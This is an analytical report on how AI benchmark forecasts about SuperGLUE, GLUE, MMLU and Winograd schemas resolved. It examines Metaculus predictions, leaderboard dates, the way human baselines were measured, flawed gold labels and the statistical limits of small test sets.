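| | *Human baseline* | *89.8* |
| 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 |
| 5 January 2021 | T5 + Meena (Google) | 90.2 |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa, ensemble | 90.3 |

*DeBERTa* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives its scores and reproduces the leaderboard as of 6 January 2021. Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* gives the date of Google's entry.

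Almost all of the rise came in the first five months, and the record then barely moved for more than a year. *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?* (Bowman, 2020), a talk from late that year, still showed T5 as the last model before the human bar on the SuperGLUE chart.

Secondary sources can distort this history. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, an unofficial record of both leaderboards, starts its chart of progress toward the SuperGLUE human baseline with BERT at 80.5, which looks like a GLUE score. BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, so models had to gain about 21 points to reach the human baseline, not about 9 as the chart suggests.

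### What the designers expected

In the 2018 GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues expected that models trained separately for each task, without outside knowledge, would be uncompetitive, because several tasks have so few training examples. This had come true by July 2019, when the best baseline without multitask training or pretraining on whole sentences scored 63.7, nearly 25 points behind the leader.

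When the same group released SuperGLUE, they expected the gap between models and people on RTE to be "difficult to close". About eighteen months later, DeBERTa reached 93.2%, against 93.6% for people, so the gap had nearly, but not fully, closed.

SuperGLUE's designers also anticipated that significant progress on the benchmark would require "substantive innovations" in areas such as learning from few examples. Bowman, one of the designers, later annotated a chart of the leading models with what was new in each. The note for RoBERTa was "Longer training, more data", and the note for T5 described a bigger model trained jointly on many labelled tasks. *DeBERTa* introduced new techniques but attributes the final jump past the human baseline to a larger model. The SuperGLUE paper never defined "substantive innovations", so a checker would mark this expectation right if they counted scale as an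 innovation, and probably wrong if they didn't.

### Four questions on Metaculus

The forecasts on Metaculus leave much less room for that kind of argument.

| Question about SuperGLUE | Community forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will a single model average 90 or more by May 2020? | 85% yes | No |
| When will a model match the human baseline? | Median 11 March 2021 | 30 December 2020 |
| What will the top score be on 14 June 2021? | Median 90.5 | 90.4 |
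| When will a model beat people with few-shot testing? | Median 30 June 2023 | Unresolved in November 2025 |

### Ninety points by May 2020

The first of these questions opened on 9 August 2019 and closed to new forecasts on 30 December. The forecasters were fairly confident, with Metaculus giving a range of 78% to 92% around the 85%.

The best model at the deadline was T5. Its paper reports a score of 88.9, which is 1.1 points short of 90, and the January 2021 leaderboard lists T5 at 89.3, which is 0.7 short. The answer is no on either figure. If the threshold had been 89, the answer would depend on whether T5's score rose before or after the deadline, and neither source dates the change.

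The forecasters expected too much progress, though their confidence was understandable. The SuperGLUE record had risen from 71.5 in May 2019 to 88.9 in October, or about 3.5 points a month. Anyone who made or revised a forecast in the last weeks of 2019 knew about T5, and the forecast needed only a small further gain in four months to come true. At the earlier pace, the last 1.1 points would have taken about ten days, but they took more than fourteen months. The miss is a counterexample to the common assumption that forecasts about AI err only by expecting too little. It gives the 85% forecast a poor Brier score of 0.72.

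The plateau has more than one possible explanation. The items that T5 still got wrong may have been much harder than the rest, or some may have had debatable answers. Few developers may have been trying to improve on its score, since a leaderboard lists only the systems that people choose to enter.

Google's T5 + Meena passed 90 on 5 January 2021, eight months after the deadline. But the question was about a "single" model, so whether that date is right depends on what "single" means.

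A single model is usually contrasted with an ensemble, in which several trained models answer each item and the developer combines their answers. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE as a single model and 90.3 as an ensemble, so only the ensemble reached 90. The whole difference came from about two dozen answers. The ensemble got 8 more items right on COPA, about 15 more on WiC and one more on CB, and the results on the other five tasks were identical.

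Neither Windows Central nor the DeBERTa paper states whether T5 + Meena was a single model, and VentureBeat reported that Google had not yet explained how it worked. If it was an ensemble, the next candidate for fulfilling the forecast is Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, which CodeSOTA lists at 90.6 in July 2021. CodeSOTA labels DeBERTa's entry an ensemble but not ERNIE 3.0's. The forecast would then have come true fourteen months late instead of eight.

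"Single" could also have a stricter meaning: one set of parameters that does all eight tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, and the rules allow every entrant to do the same. A forecaster who pictured one program reading all kinds of text might not count eight specialised copies as a single model. No system of either kind had reached 90 by May 2020, so resolving this question didn't require choosing between the two meanings, though a similar question with a later deadline might have.

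### Matching the human baseline

A year after the first question opened, the remaining gap was small. The Metaculus user Matthew_Barnett (2020) then asked *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, which was open for forecasts from 6 August to 1 November 2020. The 37 forecasters' median was 11 March 2021, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 26 December 2020 to 28 June 2021.

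The question resolved on 30 December 2020, at 01:30 UTC. *DeBERTa* gives the date as 29 December, which matches if the paper uses local time, since it was still the afternoon of the 29th at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. The median forecast was 71 days too late, so this time the crowd had expected slightly too little progress. The forecast was still good by most standards, although the result fell only four days inside the middle half of the distribution.

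The predicted event occurred by a very small margin, with DeBERTa scoring 89.9 on SuperGLUE against the human 89.8. Before rounding, the lead was about 0.09 points, which is what one pronoun in the Winograd task contributes to the overall score. DeBERTa got 140 of the 146 pronouns right, and one more mistake would have left it tied with people at 89.8. A tie would still have satisfied a question about when a model would "meet or exceed" the baseline, but not one about when a model would beat it.

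Chance can easily produce differences of this size. Replacing the 146 pronouns with new, equally hard ones would typically move the model's overall score up or down by about 0.2 points, and the other seven tasks add more chance variation.

The choice of target mattered just as much. The same result would have met a forecast of "human level on SuperGLUE by the end of 2020" by 0.1 points and missed a forecast of "90 on SuperGLUE by the end of 2020" by 0.1 points. Most readers in 2019 would have considered the two forecasts equivalent.

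*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that a system can pass the human average without passing people on every task. The single DeBERTa model beat the human figures on three of the eight tasks.

| Task | DeBERTa, single model | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 76.0 | 66.9 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 94.3 | 91.5 | +2.8 |
| BoolQ | 90.4 | 89.0 | +1.4 |
| RTE | 93.2 | 93.6 | −0.4 |
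| CB | 96.1 | 97.4 | −1.3 |
| COPA | 96.8 | 100.0 | −3.2 |
| WiC | 76.4 | 80.0 | −3.6 |
| WSC | 95.9 | 100.0 | −4.1 |

The model outscored people overall only because of MultiRC, a task with a severe exact-match metric and a human score based on only part of the test set. Without MultiRC, the model would have averaged 91.9 and people 93.1. The forecast was fulfilled as worded, but there is good reason for caution in treating the result as evidence that the model read as well as people. Microsoft itself wrote that its model was "by no means" at human-level understanding.

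### The record in June 2021

In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), 71 forecasters predicted a score instead of a date. Their median forecast was 90.46, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 90.3 to 90.79, and the actual score was 90.4.

This looks like the best forecast of the four, but it was also by far the easiest. The question opened on 14 December 2020, when the record was still below the human baseline, and closed on 13 February 2021. By then the DeBERTa ensemble had held the record at 90.3 for over five weeks. A leaderboard record doesn't normally go down, so forecasters knew the lowest possible answer almost exactly, and it was the bottom of their interquartile range. Predicting the current record would have missed by 0.1, while the crowd missed by 0.06. The leaderboard reports scores to one decimal place, so this improvement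 is too small to mean much.

Judging the crowd's foresight would require the forecasts from the first three weeks, before the two January results, because the final median also reflects what forecasters could already see on the leaderboard.

The outcome also depended on the deadline. The next record in CodeSOTA's list is ERNIE 3.0's 90.6, from July 2021, so a deadline a few weeks later might have put the result above the median instead of below it. CodeSOTA has no entry at 90.4. It leaves out scores it can't trace to a source, so a checker who used it instead of the official leaderboard would have resolved the question at 90.3.

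### Few-shot performance

All the results so far come from models fine-tuned on the tasks. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* (2020) was about models given only a few solved examples. It opened on 14 August 2020, eight days after the question about matching the human baseline. The median prediction of its 47 forecasters was 30 June 2023, and the middle half of predictions ran from 23 June 2022 to 6 March 2025.

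The crowd's medians thus put few-shot success more than two years after fine-tuned success. They aren't strictly comparable, because the few-shot question stayed open until the end of 2021, long after its forecasters had seen DeBERTa outscore people. Still, the order makes sense. *DeBERTa* says that people were extremely good at taking on a new task with little or no demonstration, and that the model still lacked this ability. In the 2020 talk, Bowman thought that good few-shot performance could be enough to show language understanding, but worried that researchers would miss other advances if they tested only that.

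In November 2025, Metaculus still listed the question as closed and awaiting resolution, which was scheduled for 31 December 2029. The median forecast date had passed more than two years earlier, and the middle half of the forecast range had ended eight months earlier. A companion question, Metaculus' *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* (2020), was also unresolved that year. Its median forecast was 107 billion parameters. To resolve it, a developer would have to publish both the model's size and its score.

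The slow rise in the SuperGLUE record does not show that the forecasters were too optimistic. According to CodeSOTA, the record reached 91.2 in February 2022 and 91.3 that October, and then developers mostly stopped submitting. None of the well-known general models, including the later GPT models, Claude, Gemini and Llama, appears on the official leaderboard. Their developers had little to gain from submitting. In January 2021, Bowman had already told VentureBeat that SuperGLUE could probably detect no further progress "beyond a small remaining margin". Developers had even less reason to submit few-shot results, because the leaderboard ranks every system by the same average, and those who want a high rank will fine-tune.

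The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether the few-shot forecast came true. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts leading models at or above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, so it is very likely that some model could now do what the question required. That would favour judging the forecast fulfilled in intent, but it wouldn't establish when a model first succeeded, which is what the forecasters were predicting. If it happened in early 2023, their median would look excellent, whereas 2025 would be at the late edge of their range.

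Someone checking the forecast could try to recover the date by running older models, few-shot, on SuperGLUE's development set, whose answers are public. These items differ from the leaderboard's, and their answers may appear in the web text used to train the models. The question's resolution criterion would determine whether a result from outside the leaderboard could settle it. Future question writers can avoid the problem by naming a second source in advance or by saying who will run the test if no developer does.

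## Choosing the human baseline

DeBERTa passed the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE in December 2020 by less than a tenth of a point, so the date when models reached "human level" on that benchmark depends on how researchers measured the human score. That score came from several groups of paid workers, and other people, or the same workers under different rules, would have scored differently.

In chess, the standard was clear. IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Language researchers have no agreed standard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers often estimate the human baseline "naively or vaguely" and then treat it as an established level for systems to beat.

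### How researchers measured people on GLUE

GLUE came out in April 2018 without human scores for its nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019) supplied them thirteen months later in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers through the Hybrid platform and paid them an average of $7.60 an hour for training and $17 an hour for the main work.

For each task, workers read short instructions and answered 20 practice items, with a button that revealed the correct answers. Anyone who scored below 65% could not continue. This was a weak filter because workers could look at the answers and then change their own. Even without looking, someone guessing at random on a task with two options would pass about 13% of the time. Nangia and Bowman deliberately set a low threshold because they only wanted to encourage a reasonable effort.

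They then drew 500 test items at random from each task, except for the small Winograd task, where they used 145 of the 147 items. Five workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. When the vote on MNLI's three options tied, they chose the label that was more common in the development data. For the sentence similarity task, they averaged the five ratings. GLUE's organisers scored the combined answers, and the average over the nine tasks was 87.1.

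Nangia and Bowman call this a conservative estimate because their workers were non-experts with very little training. They had some evidence that other people would do better. On CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, their workers scored 66.4, while the majority answers of five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference, since Nangia and Bowman asked workers whether each sentence sounded as if a native speaker had said it, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it is grammatical.

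The estimate probably understates what people can do with training, but it is probably higher than one ordinary worker would score, because a vote among five people usually cancels some of their individual mistakes.

### The task that people had already lost

The workers did worst relative to machines on QQP, the task of identifying Quora questions that have the same meaning. They scored 80.4 on accuracy and 59.5 on F1, compared with BERT's 89.3 and 72.1. Models were already ahead of people on QQP when GLUE was released, but nobody knew because GLUE's designers had not yet measured a human score. Anyone who predicted in 2018 that machines would match people on this task by 2020 was predicting something that had already happened.

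This doesn't mean that people were bad at understanding the questions. QQP's official answers follow conventions that are hard to guess. For example, they treat preparing for a job interview and preparing for a first job interview as the same question. But asking which countries offer Indian students free education counts as different from asking which European countries offer them mostly free university education. Nangia and Bowman couldn't find concise instructions that matched these answers. Their workers saw 20 examples, whereas BERT had trained on 364,000 and could learn the conventions from them.

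To see how much the extra training mattered, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on smaller samples. With 5,000 QQP examples it still beat the workers, but with 1,000 it scored below them on both measures. BERT's average across GLUE dropped from 80.5 to 68.5 when it had at most 500 examples per task. For a forecast about how well a machine performs a language task, the relevant score is 80.5, which is 6.6 points below the human average. If the forecaster meant a machine that learns a new task quickly, the gap was at least 18.6 points, because the workers had still seen far fewer examples than BERT.

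### The SuperGLUE baseline

SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8 is an average of scores that different teams collected in different ways. Wang and colleagues took the scores for four tasks from earlier papers, including RTE's from Nangia and Bowman. They measured the other four on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers could practise on up to 30 items, and only those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median went on to the test, so the scores on these four tasks represent the better half of the workers.

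The details below come from the audit by Declerck and colleagues. A dash marks something that their account doesn't give.

| Task | Items people answered | Items systems answer | How answers were combined | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
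| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | Majority of five | $17 |
| MultiRC | 166 | 166 | Majority of four | — |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | Average of individual scores | — |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | — | $3.60 |

Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay hurt the human scores. ReCoRD's workers earned less than a sixth as much as SuperGLUE's own workers, and systems beat them comfortably. The time allowed may matter too. Workers on SQuAD, the test built on Wikipedia passages, were advised to finish five questions in two minutes for the first version and to spend one minute per question for the second. These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody in the audit paid two groups differently for the same items, so it can't show how many points better pay or more time would add.

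### Crowdworkers and experts

A human baseline can change a lot depending on who is tested. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared the best language model's accuracy with mean human accuracy at deciding whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Native speakers recruited online scored about 69%, while local students who spoke English as a second language scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would therefore beat the first group but not the second.

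In that study, online workers who described themselves as experts in the English language did no better than the others, scoring 68.5% against 69.0%. The researchers think the recruitment site's category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Anyone checking a claim that a model beat "experts" should find out who classified them as experts.

MMLU, the 57-subject exam, has the widest gap between two published human figures. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports that crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. It estimates that experts would score about 89.8%.

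OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU in 2020, so models had passed the crowdworkers by the time the exam was published. No model passed the expert estimate until December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.04% (*Gemini*, 2023). A forecast that "AI will reach human level on MMLU by the end of 2021" therefore came true early or missed by two years, depending on whether the forecaster meant crowdworkers or experts.

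The researchers estimated the 89.8% without giving the exam to a group of experts. They looked up how well people at the 95th percentile did on the real exams that supplied some of the questions, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they could find no such figure, they made "an educated guess". The result describes a panel of high scorers, each answering only in their own subject, and no single person could be expected to match it.

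Gemini Ultra's lead over this estimate was only 0.24 points, far smaller than the likely error in the guesswork behind it. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, so if the true expert figure were 86%, the date would be nine months earlier. Gemini Ultra's score also benefited from making many attempts at each question and giving the majority answer when enough of them agreed, whereas the expert estimate is based on people who took their exams once and alone.

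MMLU tests knowledge as well as reading. A crowdworker who fails a question about kidney disease may have understood every sentence in it. The crowdworkers' 34.5% is therefore too low a baseline for a forecast about language understanding, and the expert figure is higher mostly because experts know more medicine, law and physics.

On GLUE, using experts instead of crowdworkers as the human baseline barely changes the date when models passed it. Replacing the crowdworkers' CoLA score with the linguists' 71.3 raises the overall human score from 87.1 to 87.6, and XLNet's 88.4 in early July 2019 beats both. The record had risen 4.5 points in the previous six weeks, so half a point corresponds to only a few days of progress.

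### One person or a vote

Suppose that five people each get 80% of two-option items right and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

If five people each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be correct about 94% of the time. Real workers gain less from voting because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

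SuperGLUE mixes the two methods. On WiC, the word-sense task, the human score of 80.0 is an average of individual scores between 79% and 82%, while most of the other tasks use a vote. WiC is one of the tasks where DeBERTa scored below the human baseline, and the gap might have been larger if that baseline had also come from a vote.

SQuAD's first version put people at a disadvantage in another way. Its makers collected at least three answers to each question, picked one as the "human prediction" and treated the rest as correct. The human score therefore measures how often one worker chose the same words as the others, and a worker who marked a slightly longer phrase lost credit for it. Declerck and colleagues report that the best systems beat people on exact match by 8.3 points on the first version and by 4.1 points on the second, where the human answer came from a vote. The two versions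 differ in other ways, so the change in method can't account for the whole drop in the lead.

Either method can be appropriate, but the choice should depend on the forecast's wording rather than on which one a dataset used. A forecast that said "as well as a typical person" should be compared with the individual average, while a vote is closer to "as well as careful people can do it".

### When the official answer is wrong

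Researchers score people against gold labels, the official answers that other people wrote earlier. If 5% of the labels are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 95%.

Declerck and colleagues went through SuperGLUE's tasks and found many doubtful labels. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the gold label, it is bad to wash your hair with it. A MultiRC passage reports that an art collector died at 81, but the answers "at the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled true and "81" is labeled false. A careful reader therefore can't earn the exact-match point for that question. MultiRC gave DeBERTa its overall lead over people, so errors like these are directly relevant to when machines matched the human baseline.

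The audit picked out these examples to show that the problem exists and gives no error rate for whole tasks. Wrong labels also lower models' scores, but a fine-tuned model has seen thousands of labels from the same source and can learn their patterns, including the mistaken ones. In CB, for instance, a claim that follows "I don't think" is usually labeled as one the speaker denies. Someone who distinguishes between not thinking a claim is true and thinking it is false will lose points on those examples.

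In 2022, 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen tried six WiC items. The majority agreed with the gold label on only three. For example, the dataset labels "fall" as having the same sense in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Six items are too few to estimate how often the majority disagrees with the gold label across the dataset, but they show that adding voters won't always bring the human score closer to 100%.

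Nangia and Bowman tried to separate hard items from badly defined ones by looking only at items where all five workers agreed. On these items, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. Nangia and Bowman take the large increases on QQP and MRPC, the other paraphrase task, as evidence that imprecise guidelines had lowered human scores.

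That comparison favors people, though, because it removes the items that people found difficult and keeps those that BERT found difficult. A fair comparison would also need a way to remove items that confuse models for reasons unrelated to language. Anyone checking a forecast has to rescore a model on the same unanimous items before comparing it with the 93.7 baseline, because scores on the full test aren't comparable.

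Bowman suggested in the 2020 slides that future datasets should aim for hard items on which people score above 99%, with at least 100,000 of them so that models near the ceiling can still be told apart. A human baseline that high would leave far less to dispute. Bowman also called building such datasets slow, expensive and risky.

### Different items for people and machines

On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a sample of the test and systems answered all of it. Declerck and colleagues call this the most glaring problem with the comparison. This matters less than it sounds if the sample is random, because a random sample makes the human score imprecise but favours neither side on average.

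Human workers answered 89 of 100 BoolQ questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 94%. DeBERTa's 90.4% is well inside that range. One more correct answer from the workers would have raised the overall human score by 0.125 points, more than DeBERTa's lead of 0.09. On COPA, the workers scored 100 out of 100, but a group with a true accuracy of 97% would do that about one time in twenty.

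MultiRC is a less clear case. Declerck and colleagues list it as one of the three tasks where people answered the full test set, but Wang and colleagues note that its human score comes from an earlier release, which contained only part of the current dataset. If that part was easier or harder than the rest, the comparison is biased as well as imprecise.

### Whether models were superhuman in 2023

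By the time of the audit, the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE's leaderboard, 23rd on GLUE's and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. Many people took this to mean that models had become superhuman at these tasks. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for this, and that nobody could claim the opposite either, because no one had compared models and humans under proper conditions.

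The audit relies mostly on documents describing how each dataset's makers measured human performance, and it looks for differences in the items, scoring and pay. Its only new human data are the answers of the 25 people in Copenhagen to six items. This evidence is enough to show that a narrow lead over the human baseline on SuperGLUE proves little. It is weaker against large leads, because the audit doesn't estimate how much higher a better baseline would be.

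One of their supporting arguments also looks doubtful. They infer that the systems had learned quirks of the data because, on some GLUE tasks, the systems scored lower on the items where people were unanimous. The clearest drop was BERT's on the Winograd task, from 65.1 to 59.3. But a system that always gives the same answer also scores 65.1 on that task, so the drop probably reflects a different mix of right answers among the unanimous items.

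### One score history and three human baselines

The SuperGLUE record shows how much these choices can change the date on which a forecast counts as fulfilled. The published human score of 89.8 combines votes on some tasks with individual averages on others. A more consistent baseline would use either a single worker on every task or a vote on every task. Nobody has published either score, so calculating them requires some assumptions.

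If individuals scored two points below the vote on each of the six tasks that used one, the overall score for a single worker would fall by 6 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1.5 points, to 88.3. Two points is a cautious guess, since the gap was 14 points in the example with unrelated mistakes. If every task had used a vote, and voting had raised WiC from 80 to 86 and left ReCoRD unchanged, the overall score would rise by 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 points, to 90.5.

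| Human baseline | Score | First system to reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker on every task (assumed) | 88.3 | T5 | October 2019 |
| Published mixture | 89.8 | DeBERTa | 29 December 2020 |
| A vote on every task (assumed) | 90.5 | ERNIE 3.0 | July 2021 |

The dates span 21 months, even though the questions and workers are the same in each row. A forecast of "human level on SuperGLUE by the end of 2020" was fulfilled under the first two baselines but not the third.

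The choice of baseline also changes how accurate the forecasters appear. Against the published figure, the Metaculus crowd's median date of 11 March 2021 was slightly too late. If the baseline had used a vote on every task, the median would have been about four months too early. If it had used a single worker, the event would have happened before the question opened. Metaculus was right to resolve the question on the published figure, because the question was about that figure, but the small error in the median is weak evidence about whether the crowd foresaw machines reading as well as people.

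If WiC's voters had made unrelated mistakes, using the vote on every task would give a human baseline of 91.6, above the leaderboard record of 91.3 as of October 2022. The Copenhagen answers make such a large gain from voting unlikely.

Checkers wouldn't have to guess at any of this if dataset makers published each person's answers, as Declerck and colleagues recommend. A checker could then compute scores for the average worker, the best worker and the vote from the same data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for other details that would also help with language tests: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Nangia and Bowman's paper covers most of this list but leaves out the total number of workers and their backgrounds.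 The MMLU expert estimate had no participants, so it couldn't meet the standard.

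## Winograd-style tests and the forecasts made about them

SuperGLUE's Winograd task, on which people scored 100% and DeBERTa 95.9%, is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the challenge in a 2011 paper as a replacement for the Turing test. People soon began to forecast how well programs would do on it and whether a high score would mean anything.

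### How a schema works

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque took the name from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence and because "they" advocated violence in the other.

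In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, an expanded 2012 version of the proposal, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern required schemas to be easy for readers, ideally so easy that they wouldn't notice the ambiguity. They also ruled out pairs that a program could solve without considering the whole sentence. For example, if women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, "they" can only refer to the women. A sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast has a subtler fault, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. Changing the racecar to a delivery truck fixes this. They called a schema "Google-proof" if word statistics from a large body of text wouldn't reliably give the answer.

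The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will give the same answer for both trophy sentences, but the correct answer changes, so it will get one right and one wrong. Any rule that ignores the changed word has this problem, so its expected score is 50%, the same as guessing.

Levesque and colleagues thought that people answer the questions by using background knowledge, and that a program would have to do the same. They expected that the most likely way to succeed would be to write knowledge down in a formal language and reason from it. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it", but a system using statistics alone would not conform to the spirit of the test. Their expectation about methods turned out to be wrong. Their remark about the spirit of the test is useful when checking forecasts because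 they explained in advance what a pass was supposed to show.

### How well people do

The designers expected people to score close to 100%. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz tested two groups of nine people, mostly computer science students at New York University, on opposite halves of 89 schemas (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016). The groups gave the intended answers 92% and 93% of the time. An earlier study by David Bender, with 403 online workers, found 92.1%.

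Some of the shortfall came from bad schemas. On three of the 178 sentences, fewer than half of the participants chose the answer the designers intended. On 62 of the 89 schemas, at least eight of the nine people got each half right, and the designers selected their contest items from those 62. People would therefore probably score well above 92% on the contest items, although the designers set the pass mark at a conservative 90%.

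*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists nine human scores on this test and related ones, ranging from 86.5% to 96.1%. The lowest comes from a footnote in another paper that doesn't describe the method, so it is a poor human baseline.

### The 2016 contest

The software company Nuance offered $25,000 to the first team to pass the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose rules required a score of 90% in each of two rounds. The first round used pronoun problems taken from books and other texts, such as whether a donkey or the wart on its leg disappeared. Only the second round used Winograd schemas. According to Artificial Detective's *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019), a blog post by a would-be entrant, the organisers postponed the contest twice and changed its format shortly before the deadline.

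In July 2016, six systems from four teams attempted 60 pronoun problems. Guessing would have scored about 44%, because some problems had more than two options. The best score was 58% (35 correct), but Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that two versions of one team's system reached it only after the organisers corrected the punctuation in the input files. On the original files, no system scored above 48% (29 correct).

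Neither figure is strong evidence of understanding. A program that guessed would get at least 29 right nearly 30% of the time. It would get 35 or more only about 2% of the time, but at least one of six independent guessers would do so about 10% of the time.

The organisers never held the second round because no system reached 90%. The only contest named after Winograd schemas therefore never tested any program on one, so anyone who uses 58% as the baseline for later progress on schemas is comparing different tests.

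### From 57% to 90%

Outside the contest, researchers tested their systems on 273 sentences from the published collection. Kocijan and colleagues give these scores.

| Date | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | A group of language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
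| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

In 2019, another team built WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar sentences. Fine-tuning on it helped raise the record by almost 18 points in six months.

A score of 90.1% is 246 correct answers, the fewest that clear the contest's 90% mark. The same system scored 87.5% on the pronoun problems, so it would have been eliminated in the first round if the contest had used those items. Another 2019 system scored 90.0% on the pronoun problems but only 75.1% on the schemas. No system in the survey's table reached 90% on both.

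A forecast that a machine would "score 90% on Winograd schemas by the end of 2019" was fulfilled as worded, but it is less clear that one would have "met the contest's conditions" by then. The Winograd task in GLUE and SuperGLUE is the best substitute for the contest's missing second round, because its test schemas came from an unpublished collection and the organisers kept the answers hidden. Models had passed 90% on it by July 2019.

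### What 273 sentences can distinguish

If a system's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent sentences has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error for a guesser on 273 sentences is about 3 points, so 95% of guessers would score within about 6 points of 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the system that scored 90.1% runs from about 86% to 93%.

Some critics thought the test was too small. Kocijan and colleagues quote a warning that if a researcher tries ten random guessers, the best score has more than a one-in-three chance of exceeding 55%. Scores in the fifties are therefore weak evidence. Kocijan and colleagues reply that the designers wanted to distinguish systems scoring near 50% from people scoring near 95%, and that even 100 sentences are more than enough for this. Both points are right. The test can easily distinguish a guesser from a person, or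 the 72.5% score of May 2019 from the 90.1% score of November.

The test is too small to show whether the November system was as good as Bender's online workers, whose score of 92.1% is inside the system's confidence interval. It also can't show that the system's true accuracy was above 90%, because a system with a true accuracy of 88% would get at least 246 sentences right about one time in six. GPT-2 and the fine-tuned BERT differed by only five sentences, which is too few to rank them on their totals alone.

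These calculations treat the sentences as a random sample, but Ernest Davis wrote most of them, at about three schemas an hour. According to the survey, only one schema deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, and the collection hardly covers crafts or farming. More sentences of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without filling those gaps.

### Two forecasts about contests that never took place

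The organisers planned the next contest for February 2018 in New Orleans. One of them, Charles Ortiz, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that he didn't think anybody would pass. In Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), 72 forecasters gave a 33% chance that the contest would show significant progress.

The 2018 contest did not take place. The contest's website, Commonsense Reasoning, lists it as "offered" that year, but Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz state in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a page maintained by the organisers, that the contest was "run once, in 2016". Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 13 June 2018.

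Three days later, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018) asked forecasters to predict the top result in another future contest. The median of 77 forecasters was 88.7, and the middle half of Metaculus's combined forecast ranged from 81.7 to 93.0. That contest never happened either, and the question resolved as ambiguous at the end of 2020.

Both forecasts were conditional on a contest being held. Without one, a forecast of its best score is neither right nor wrong, and the forecasters earn no credit or blame. Counting the cancelled 2018 contest as no progress would give the 33% forecast a fairly good Brier score of 0.11, but it would reward people for a cancellation they may not have foreseen, when the question was meant to test what they knew about AI.

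Discarding such questions can also distort the record. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023) write in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* that the prize ended in 2018 because no system had reached the target. If sponsors end prizes because progress is slow, questions likely to resolve "no" will be discarded more often than those likely to resolve "yes", and scoring only the resolved questions will overstate how often AI met its targets.

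Published scores suggest what might have happened. The best 2018 result on the 273 sentences was 63.7%, so Ortiz was almost certainly right that nobody was ready to pass. For the 2019/2020 question, the leading scores were 90.1% on the schemas and 90.0% on the pronoun problems, both close to the crowd's median forecast of 88.7.

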